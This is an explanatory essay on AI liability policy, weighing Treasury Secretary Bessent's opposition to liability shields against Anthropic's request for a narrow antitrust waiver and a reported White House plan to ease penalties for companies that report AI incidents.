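Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused AI companies of wanting a much bigger concession. On 15 September 2026 he urged the House Financial Services Committee not to give them "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He claimed that the companies were offering to slow down together if the government waived their liability. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that six days later Bessent told CNBC that they had warned of a 10 per cent chance of extinction while asking for a "liability shield". Wright (2026), in *Don’t Give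 AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, describes a growing number of current and former officials who share his suspicion of the industry and don't want AI companies to decide how the government regulates them.

The request Bessent seems to have had in mind was narrower. A few days before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the companies worked on voluntary standards. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, and the waiver would let them discuss such an agreement. It would remove some liability, since customers can sue companies for colluding, but it wouldn't affect the hospital patient's claim, which is for an injury.

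Bessent had better grounds for complaint against OpenAI, which had backed an Illinois bill containing a real liability shield. However, OpenAI had disowned that part of the bill four months before he spoke.

He also told CNBC that the companies "can slow down any time they want to". Any of them can, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others, which is a reason to let them talk to each other. His position on injuries is more convincing, because a government that relies on lawsuits to make developers careful can't also exempt them from lawsuits. But refusing an exemption only preserves existing liability, which may not be much for published weights.

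The administration may since have accepted a different kind of relief. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by the software company Emergent, says Trump's Super Intelligence Force asked agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. If this account is right, the companies would face smaller penalties from the government, but victims could still sue. That could be a good exchange when nobody has been hurt, because the authorities would otherwise hear about few such incidents. It would be a bad exchange if Larkfield could lie about its tests, wait until a journalist found out, and then avoid the fine by reporting itself.
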